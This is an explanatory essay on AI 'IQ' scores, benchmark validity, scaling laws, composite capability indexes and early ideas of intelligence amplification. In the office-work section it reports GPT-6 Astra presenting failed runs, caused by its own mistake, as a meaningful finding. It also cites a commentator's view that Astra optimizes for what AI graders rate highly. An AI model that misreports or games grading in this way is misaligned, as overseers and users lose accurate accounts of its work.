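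The dates depend heavily on the starting figures. On the public test, the top score rose from 136 to 145 in the year to April 2026. At 9 points a year, models would reach 200 about six years after that date and 300 after about seventeen. The dates also depend on measurement error, which the sample WISC-V report put at six points either way for a child's IQ. If the two offline scores have the same margin and their errors are independent, the combined margin is about 8.5 points, so the gain of 20 could be anywhere from 11.5 to 28.5. The yearly rate would then be between 9 and 23 points, and models would take between three and seven years to reach 200.

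Even with perfect measurements, the projection needs six assumptions:

1. Tracking AI tested o3 and GPT-5.6 in the same way. This is plausible, since both figures come from the offline set.
2. The pace will continue. Two scores can't show this, and the offline record did not rise steadily. Model after model stopped at or below 130 before GPT-5.6 reached 136.
3. Each gain of 15 points is the same amount of ability. This fails, because IQ points number the ranks of people.
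4. The test can register a score of 200 or 300. This also fails.
5. Somebody has established what such a score is worth by testing people. Nobody has, and for 300 there are not enough people.
6. A score means the same in a model as in a person. This is unproven, and much of the recent evidence is against it.

The fourth assumption is the easiest to check. The 35-question test on Mensa Norway's website gives scores only between 85 and 145. o1 got 25 answers right, for a score of about 119. If all 35 are worth 145, each extra right answer adds about 2.6 points. At that rate, a score of 200 would take about 56 right answers.

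Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 on the same test, and Tracking AI has given other models scores in the 70s. Mensa Norway would not report any of these scores, so Tracking AI apparently uses its own conversion at the ends of the scale. A difference between 145 and 147 therefore does not show which model is better.

Mreža takes the small gaps between the top models' scores in April 2026 as a sign that the leading companies are converging. They may be, but a test that is too easy would also produce small gaps, because the top models would all score near its ceiling.

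Tests with human norms are too easy for the best models, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a harder test with nine subtests. On the human test, people repeat or reorder strings of up to nine digits, while the new version goes up to 1,600 items. Even so, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question right on all four memory subtests. No person could recall 1,600 digits after hearing them once, so the researchers standardized the test against the results of models. It therefore has no human norms and can't give an IQ.

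### Leaked questions, input format and repeated attempts

If a model's training text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this contamination. The Mensa Norway test has been online for years, and people discuss its solutions in public.

In an invented example, two models each answer 25 of 35 puzzles correctly. The first works out all 25. The second has memorized 10 answers and solves 15 of the 25 puzzles that are new to it, or 60%. On a fresh set of 35 puzzles, the first model should again get about 25 right, but the second should get only about 21. At 2.6 IQ points per answer, the second model's score would fall by about 10 points.

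The 20-point gap between o3's public and offline scores fits this explanation. But the offline puzzles might be harder, or Lott might have scored them on a slightly different scale. Someone could check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. If their average IQ is the same on both sets, memory is the most likely explanation for the gap in o3's scores.

Keeping the questions offline doesn't solve the problem completely. Whenever Lott tests a model, the questions pass through the servers of the company that runs it, and the company could train on them. A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing Lott's. The model would then be better at that kind of puzzle and perhaps at nothing else, like the boy who practised pattern puzzles for a month.

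Input format can matter even more than leaks. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) reproduces the public scores for April 2026, which list several models twice.

| Model | Puzzles described in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
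| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus ranks in the top 3% of humanity or in the bottom 12%, depending on the format of the test. The two formats are different tests, because whoever describes a puzzle in words has already recognized the shapes, counted them and decided which details matter. The model then only has to find the rule, while a person who takes the test has to do all of these steps.

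GPT-5.4 Pro is an outlier, scoring 72 points lower on the text version of the test than on the image version. A real weakness with text is unlikely, since GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 133 in the same format. Money.bg also reports that a GPT Pro model with 73 on the public test had the top offline score of 130, although it calls the model GPT-5.4 Pro in one place and GPT-5.5 Pro in another. The most likely explanation is a fault in the public test run, such as answers that never arrived or that the scoring program misread. The score fell by half when only the format changed, which is a reason to check the model's answers before drawing any conclusion from it.

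Gaps between formats can also close in newer models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures of balanced scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% in words and 69% in pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% in both.

Repeated attempts are a simpler matter of probability. If a model has a chance p of solving a puzzle each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

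1 − (1 − p)^k

Repeated attempts can raise a model's score. A model that solves a puzzle half the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Tracking AI gives models less of this advantage because it repeats a question only after a refusal, not after a wrong answer. Averaging several runs also keeps one lucky run from setting the score. But other scores may come from a model's best attempt, whereas the people whose results set the norms took the test once, with a time limit.

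### Whether a score means the same in a model

A person's score on pattern puzzles is useful because it helps predict their other abilities. If a model's score doesn't predict its other abilities in the same way, a score of 136 means something different for a model than it does for a person, even if the questions were secret and the scoring was fair.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers have to establish this before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's. The property they ask for is measurement invariance. A test has it if test takers with the same ability have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

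F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ (xi) is the underlying ability, and F is the distribution of scores. In a common simple version, each score depends on ability in a straight line:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α (alpha) is the score of a test taker with average ability, λ (lambda) is how strongly the score depends on ability, and ε (epsilon) is the effect of chance. If α or λ differs between people and models, the same score indicates a different level of ability in each.

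Suppose a subtest asks people to repeat strings of numbers. A person of average ability scores 10 (α = 10), and each SD of ability above the human average adds 2 points (λ = 2). Ignoring chance, a person who scores 16 is three SDs above average, with an IQ of 145. A language model has the whole string in its input and can refer back to any digit, so even a weak model might score 16. If α is 16 and λ is 0.5 for models, that score corresponds to average ability, or an IQ of 100, and the human formula would overrate the model by 45 points. These numbers are invented, and researchers would need a representative sample of models to estimate the real ones. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody knows what such a sample would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are adaptations of the same few originals.

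The problem also affects comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Suppose training on legal texts raises a model's law score by ten percentage points and lowers its chemistry score by ten. The model now answers about 176 more law questions correctly and 30 fewer chemistry questions, so its overall score rises. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to call that a rise in general intelligence, and an IQ calculated from such scores has the same weakness.

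Most studies of whether human tests work on models have used personality and attitude questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* summarizes an earlier experiment that gave three models a standard personality test. The models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites. Their answers did not group into the five traits found in people, even though a common check of consistency gave good results.

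In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users whose profiles differed only in race. None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour, and models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Many models also changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

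In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four older models a survey about product recommendations in an online shop, and the answers generally fitted together as human answers do. But each model could see its earlier answers when it chose the next one, which makes consistency easier. Consistency is also a weaker requirement than Jung and colleagues set, because a model can answer a survey consistently and still behave differently from its answers.

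This bears only indirectly on IQ tests, because their puzzles have right answers, while a questionnaire relies on the model to describe itself accurately. The more relevant worry is that a model may find the right answer by the wrong method. *Large Language Model Psychometrics (2025)*, a review of the field, reports that leading reasoning models such as o3 matched human accuracy on some tests but often relied on rules that the test makers had not intended. For example, if every puzzle in a set with a large black shape has the same answer, a model could succeed by looking for black shapes, but it would fail once someone changed the colours.

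There is better evidence that models that score well on one ability test tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* compares 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* reports that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks are positive, with an average of 0.82. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, one factor accounts for 90% of the variation, and the pattern remains after the researchers remove the general improvement over time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* reviews earlier studies, which found lower average correlations, from 0.56 to 0.73, though the individual correlations were still mostly positive.

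So a model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on others, and this is the best argument for giving models a single score. It isn't enough to give them an IQ, because the common factor describes how models differ from one another and has no link to the scale on which people differ. Sühr and colleagues also suggest that the factor could simply be training compute, since larger models with more training data tend to do better at everything. In that case it would be useful for ranking models, but it would not be the general factor that psychologists find in people.

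### Mistakes on simple questions

An examiner can assume that a person who solves difficult equations can also count to six, but that assumption is less safe for a language model.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and other Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, so that the researchers could see whether a model that solves one also solves the others.

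The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Given several attempts, they succeeded at least once on every family of questions. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

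Part of that gap is unavoidable. A model or person that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four questions in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary reader. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

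The results show that the order of difficulty is different for models than for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less there than on text. People find counting mugs far easier than the mathematics and programming that the same models do well. An IQ test relies on a shared order of difficulty, because success on the hard questions is meant to indicate that the test taker can also do easier things the test leaves out.

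This also happens outside perception. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very low in wisdom, saying that it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement of a new model in November 2026, but an IQ score would not reveal such a weakness.

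### The case for a rough yardstick

The main defence of AI IQ scores is that they are convenient. When VentureBeat covered the launch of AI IQ, it quoted the technology commentator Thibaut Mélen, who found progress "much easier to understand" on Shea's charts than on another giant leaderboard table. Others in the same article called the framework misleading. Mélen has a point, because few readers know whether 45% on Humanity's Last Exam is good, while nearly everyone has some idea of what IQs of 100 and 130 mean. Unfortunately, that familiarity also leads people to compare the scores with human ones.

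The scores have firmer support as a ranking of models. Sühr and colleagues, who reject benchmarks as measures of intelligence, agree that they are useful for comparing models. They cite research on image recognition in which scientists rebuilt well-known test sets from scratch. The programs' accuracy changed noticeably, but their ranking stayed the same. But rankings are reliable only for models trained on the same data, and competing companies train on different data, so a gap of two or three points between their models is weak evidence that one is better.

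A test can rank AI systems without placing them on a human scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, gives o3 about 147, which looks like an IQ but isn't one. Tracking AI's offline scores are also useful for comparing models. The rise from o3's 116 to GPT-5.6's 136 is reasonable evidence that models got better at unfamiliar pattern puzzles in those 15 months, whether or not either model has an IQ.

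## Testing whether scaling raises general ability

The top offline IQ score for a language model rose by 20 points in 15 months, but that figure can't show whether scaling caused the rise. Over the same period, developers enlarged their models, gathered more text, changed their training methods and let models work longer on each question. To measure the effect of scale, researchers have to compare models that differ mainly in scale. They also have to check whether the larger models do better at most tasks or only at a few.

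### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next token isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited text. A and B set how large those errors are, while α and β (beta)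 set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion settings and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. This makes the size term 0.083 and the text term 0.163, and adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. The table shows what the formula predicts if a developer keeps doubling both the size and the text.

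| Size and text | Compute | Loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 1.9366 | |
| 2 times | 4 | 1.8903 | 0.0463 |
| 4 times | 16 | 1.8528 | 0.0375 |
| 8 times | 64 | 1.8223 | 0.0305 |

Each doubling takes four times as much compute as the previous one and yields about 81% of its gain. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens. With 64 times the compute, the number falls to 6.2, and no amount of compute would bring it below 5.4.

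The exact constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula and found noticeably different values, but the gains still shrank with every doubling.

### From prediction error to ability

Altman described progress differently in his February 2025 essay "Three Observations". According to Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". As a formula, this is

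intelligence = k × log(resources)

where k is a constant. Multiplying the resources by ten always adds the same amount. If going from $10 million to $100 million raises a model's intelligence by one step, the next step costs $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion. On its own, the rule describes steeply rising costs. Altman's optimism depends on a second claim, that the economic and social value of each further step grows faster than exponentially.

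Altman's rule does not follow from the scaling law, because loss approaches a floor while a logarithm can rise forever. Altman also gives no unit of intelligence, so nobody can test the rule as it stands. Almost any steady improvement can look logarithmic on a suitably chosen scale.

Loss is measurable, but it is a poor guide to particular abilities. Suppose a model has to get 20 steps right to finish a task. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. A small improvement in each step can therefore turn a task that a model usually fails into one it usually completes. A model can also lower its average loss by learning more names and dates without getting better at reasoning.

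### Comparing models of different sizes

To test whether scale raises ability in general, researchers need to measure it across many tasks. Most benchmarks are useful only for a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models from different years. For each benchmark, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve of this kind:

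expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − b)))

C is the model's general capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. This is close to the Rasch model for people, except that each benchmark has its own steepness. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Another ten points of capability would add only ten percentage points, so the benchmark would no longer distinguish well between the best models.

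Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The scale is arbitrary, since Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability, but the index is not based on human norms.

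Epoch AI's data include several model families whose members differ mainly in size. One is Qwen2.5-Coder, a set of programming models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024.

| Settings | Index score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87 | 63 to 99 |
| 1.5 billion | 102 | 88 to 111 |
| 3 billion | 107 | 94 to 115 |
| 7 billion | 113 | 102 to 119 |
| 14 billion | 116 | 107 to 122 |
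| 32 billion | 119 | 110 to 124 |

The score rises with every increase in size. The ranges for neighbouring models overlap, but those for the smallest and largest do not. The gains shrink as the models grow. Doubling from 1.5 to 3 billion settings adds about five points, and doubling from 7 to 14 billion adds about three. The scaling law predicts shrinking gains when a developer enlarges a model without giving it more text.

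Size predicts ability much less well when the models come from different developers. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B both came out in September 2023 and both score 112 on the index, although Falcon has about 25 times as many parameters. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scores 142, while Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scores 129 despite being 13 times larger. Better training text and methods can evidently make up for a large difference in size. A forecaster who credits all recent progress to larger models will overestimate how much the next increase in size can do by itself.

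### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added

OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, combined two newer uses of compute. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's settings to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The second is that the model learns to write out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it can spend more compute on a hard question. Developers call these systems reasoning models.

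Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the new methods, because developers improved other things at the same time and Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

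Pairs of closely related models give a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with the same number of parameters. The ordinary version scores 139 and the reasoning version scores 145. Google's first attempt gained only one point, from 135 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 136 for its reasoning version. The two larger gains each equal about a year of progress at the earlier pace, with no increase in model size.

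Reinforcement learning depends on a good grader. A program can check a numerical answer or run code, but judging whether a business plan is sensible is much harder. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so they may overstate how far the gains spread to other tasks. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra shows the effect of depending on a grader in training. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted, and reports that most users' feedback has been negative.

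### Whether ability rises as one thing

The AI benchmark studies mentioned earlier found a strong general factor, so a model that is better at mathematics will probably also be better at science questions and programming.

Correlations like these are easier to find when the models differ widely in ability. The models in Epoch's data range from 54 to 162 on the index, and almost any test would rank a model at 160 above one at 100. The ranking of the few models at the top can depend on the subject being tested. Similarly, nearly all professional basketball players are taller than average, but height alone is a poor guide to which professionals will win a game.

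The scores for autumn 2026 show both the shared rise across subjects and the differences between them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra's mathematics score of 170 is a record, but its software engineering score of 164 is below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch puts subject scores on the same scale as the overall score, so a 170 in mathematics means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with an overall score of 170.

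The gap between Astra's two subjects is six points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. That is small compared with the 16-point gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Astra. Ability on these benchmarks has therefore risen broadly, with some subjects a few months ahead of others. The order of the top models is less certain, because scores near the top have a margin of error of roughly three points either way, which is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

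The trend also closely predicted the score of OpenAI's Astra. Epoch fitted its line for reasoning models to record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September, the day Astra launched, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% range from 162 to 171, and Astra scored 166.

Developers may still be improving their models' benchmark scores faster than their other abilities. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which prevents companies from reporting only their best results but not from training for well-known benchmarks. To find out how much this training matters, researchers have to look at work that nobody designed as a benchmark.

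### Mathematical proofs and office work

Unsolved mathematical problems are good evidence because no answer exists to memorize. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. A month later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Generations of specialists had failed to prove it, so this is much stronger evidence of AI's ability than an IQ score could be.

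*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 successes in the October results give a rough success rate of 9%. No human mathematician could make progress on so many open problems in so many areas, but a list of successes alone would not have shown that the model failed on the other 91%.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so a model can learn from millions of graded attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, so we can learn little more about the best models from that benchmark.

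The results are different for office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

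In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and repeated the runs. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

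In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest to top the Epoch index. Again, none met the standard for employees. So a model can have the highest general score on record and still be unable to take over an ordinary research job.

These tests may make progress look slower than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Requiring models to meet every item also hides partial progress, since a model that improves from meeting 65% of the items to 90% still fails. But someone has to find and fix the remaining 10%, which may take as long as doing the task from scratch.

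The Remote Labor Index avoids part of this problem by reporting the share of freelance projects that AI completes to a standard a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, although better software around the models accounts for some of the gain. Fable 5 scores fewer than five points above Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, so a modest difference on that index can correspond to nearly twice as many completed projects.

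GDPx, a benchmark from November 2026, has 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that the top score rose from 12% at launch to 19.3% within the month. GPT-6.2 Astra holds the record, followed by Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Scores are low partly because the developers wanted to leave room for future models to improve. Safety filters also lower both leaders' scores by blocking some work in biology and cybersecurity. Even so, the results show that models that can solve famous mathematical problems fail most hard professional tasks.

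Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, gives Fable 5.2 more credit in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set its lights and read its knob, and wrote six working games on the first try. Mollick concludes that Fable is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but still far behind in some areas. His examples are impressive but few, and he chose and judged them himself.

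Hector Zenil's team published a more abstract test in *Nature Communications*. A model is given a sequence of digits and has to find a short rule that produces it and predicts how it continues. For 010101010101, a program that prints those twelve digits would be correct but would show no understanding of the pattern. A program that repeats "01" six times is shorter, and further repeats would continue the sequence. The team found that newer versions of language models were not reliably better than older ones, and that its own method, which searches for short programs, beat the language models on short sequences of zeros and ones.

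This is evidence against a steady rise in every kind of ability, but it has two weaknesses. The team first posted the work in March 2025, long before the models that produced the mathematical results of 2026. The team also based the winning method on the same mathematical theory as the test. A specialized program can beat a language model at finding short rules without being more capable overall, just as a chess program can beat it at chess.

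### How a change of tests moved a model from fifth to first

Any overall score depends on which tests go into it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, showed how much when it revised its Intelligence Index twice in one week. On 3 September 2026, it gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That put Astra in fifth place, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* covers the events that followed.

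| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, at Astra's launch | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered, and added harder tests of software work and office automation. It also raised the share of secret tests from 20% to 45% to make it harder for companies to train on the questions. But neither model had changed, so Fable's score fell 13 points and Astra's fell 8 only because the tests were different. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tied with Astra at launch, ended up six points behind it.

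The tied models also have different strengths. Fable did better at knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra did better at automating office tasks and at software work through a command line. Astra also cost less, at $3.26 per task compared with Fable's $7.63. However, Epoch ranks Fable ahead of Astra in software engineering, and Kan and colleagues call the later GPT-6.2 Astra bad at it. Even within a category as narrow as software engineering, a model can lead on some skills and trail on others.

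The software around a model sometimes matters more than the choice of test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did this with OpenAI's own software connecting it to the games. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7%. The higher figure shows what the complete system can do, while the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. A forecaster who compares Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the standard software will see a jump in ability that may not exist.

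### The dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that better tests can't solve such problems. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To express it as one number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. They think there will always be another equally reasonable set of weights that gives a very different number.

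Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in practical judgement, while model B scores 70 and 65. If both subjects count equally, A has the higher average, 70 to 67.5. If judgement counts three times as much as mathematics, B has the higher average, 66.25 to 60. Further testing could not settle which model is more intelligent, because the disagreement is about how much each subject should count.

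Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, so neither a silly error nor an excellent result on one type of task proves whether a model has general intelligence. On their view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Astra's failed pilot experiment are both evidence, and neither cancels the other.

Epoch's method addresses part of the objection. Its statistical model estimates each benchmark's weight from the pattern of results, so nobody sets the weights by hand. But people still choose which benchmarks to include, and a skill that no benchmark tests gets no weight.

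Brock, a technology writer, makes the more basic objection, following the psychologist Joel Michell, that a quantity must have amounts that add up, as two one-metre lengths add up to two metres. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. Brock therefore argues that Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" means nothing until someone shows that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts. He makes the same objection to the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. School grades describe stages that children pass through, and the differences between those stages may not be amounts of intelligence or of anything else.

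Epoch's figures illustrate Brock's point. The best score on its index has risen in a straight line since late 2024. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the time horizon. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and there is no special reason to treat either scale as the measure of intelligence itself.

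The writer Scott Alexander defends a looser use of the word "intelligence" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence to strength. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean that he would win at boxing, lifting weights and almost any other test of strength. These abilities usually go together, so a single word saves time. But the question of whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one could win at boxing and the other at lifting.

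Alexander points out that people's scores on the verbal and math sections of the SAT correlate at 0.72. The strength of a person's two hands correlates at 0.76, and people still treat grip strength as a meaningful concept. He also argues that the idea of general intelligence has been productive in AI. Companies that gave large networks more compute and data did better than those that tried to program each kind of understanding separately.

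Alexander then uses strength to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. In his example, a box of steroids has a very tight lid, and someone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. The person needs enough of the right kind of strength to open the box, but nobody needs a unit to measure it. He says the example doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

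The factor studies and Epoch's index show that models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, although the pattern is weaker for practical judgement and unfamiliar professional work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that human abilities correlate because people have similar brains and upbringings, and that AI systems need not follow the same pattern, but that reply was stronger before researchers had tested many models. Alexander's rough concept is therefore good enough for saying that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-4. It can't show whether Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, and it doesn't support a figure such as an IQ of 300, which requires the kind of measurement that Brock says is missing.

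### When a trend looks too steep

AI progress can be real even if the units used to measure it are doubtful. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

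Forecasts were wrong about revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Customers found the models useful enough to pay for, even if the models could not replace whole employees.

Todd's results are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast merely because it predicts rapid progress. But they cover only 18 months, and forecasters who were too cautious in that period may be too bold in the next. Todd also found that one group, the leaders of AI companies, had been slightly too optimistic, and several of the predictions about machine IQ come from them.

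A sceptic can make a fairer test by choosing a measure and a date in advance. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. A record below 166 on that date would be evidence of a slowdown, and one above 176 would suggest progress had sped up again.

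## Measuring whether people gain ability from language models

Language models do far better on benchmarks than they did two years ago, but the popular claim is about the abilities of the people who use them. Psychologists and engineers proposed using machines to raise human intelligence long before anyone trained a language model, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

### Intelligence amplification before language models

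In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby reasoned that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Machines can amplify selection, so he concluded that they might amplify intellectual power much as engines amplify physical power. Suppose a computer proposes 1,000 designs for a bridge, and an engineer can recognize the only good one. Together they have selected one design in a thousand, which the engineer might never have thought of without the computer.

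In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he spent about 85% of his thinking time preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while people set the goals and judged the results. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, someone like Licklider could get through almost seven times as much in a day (1 / 0.15 = 6.7) without thinking any better. He acknowledged that the partnership might be temporary, lasting 10 to 500 years before machines could manage without people.

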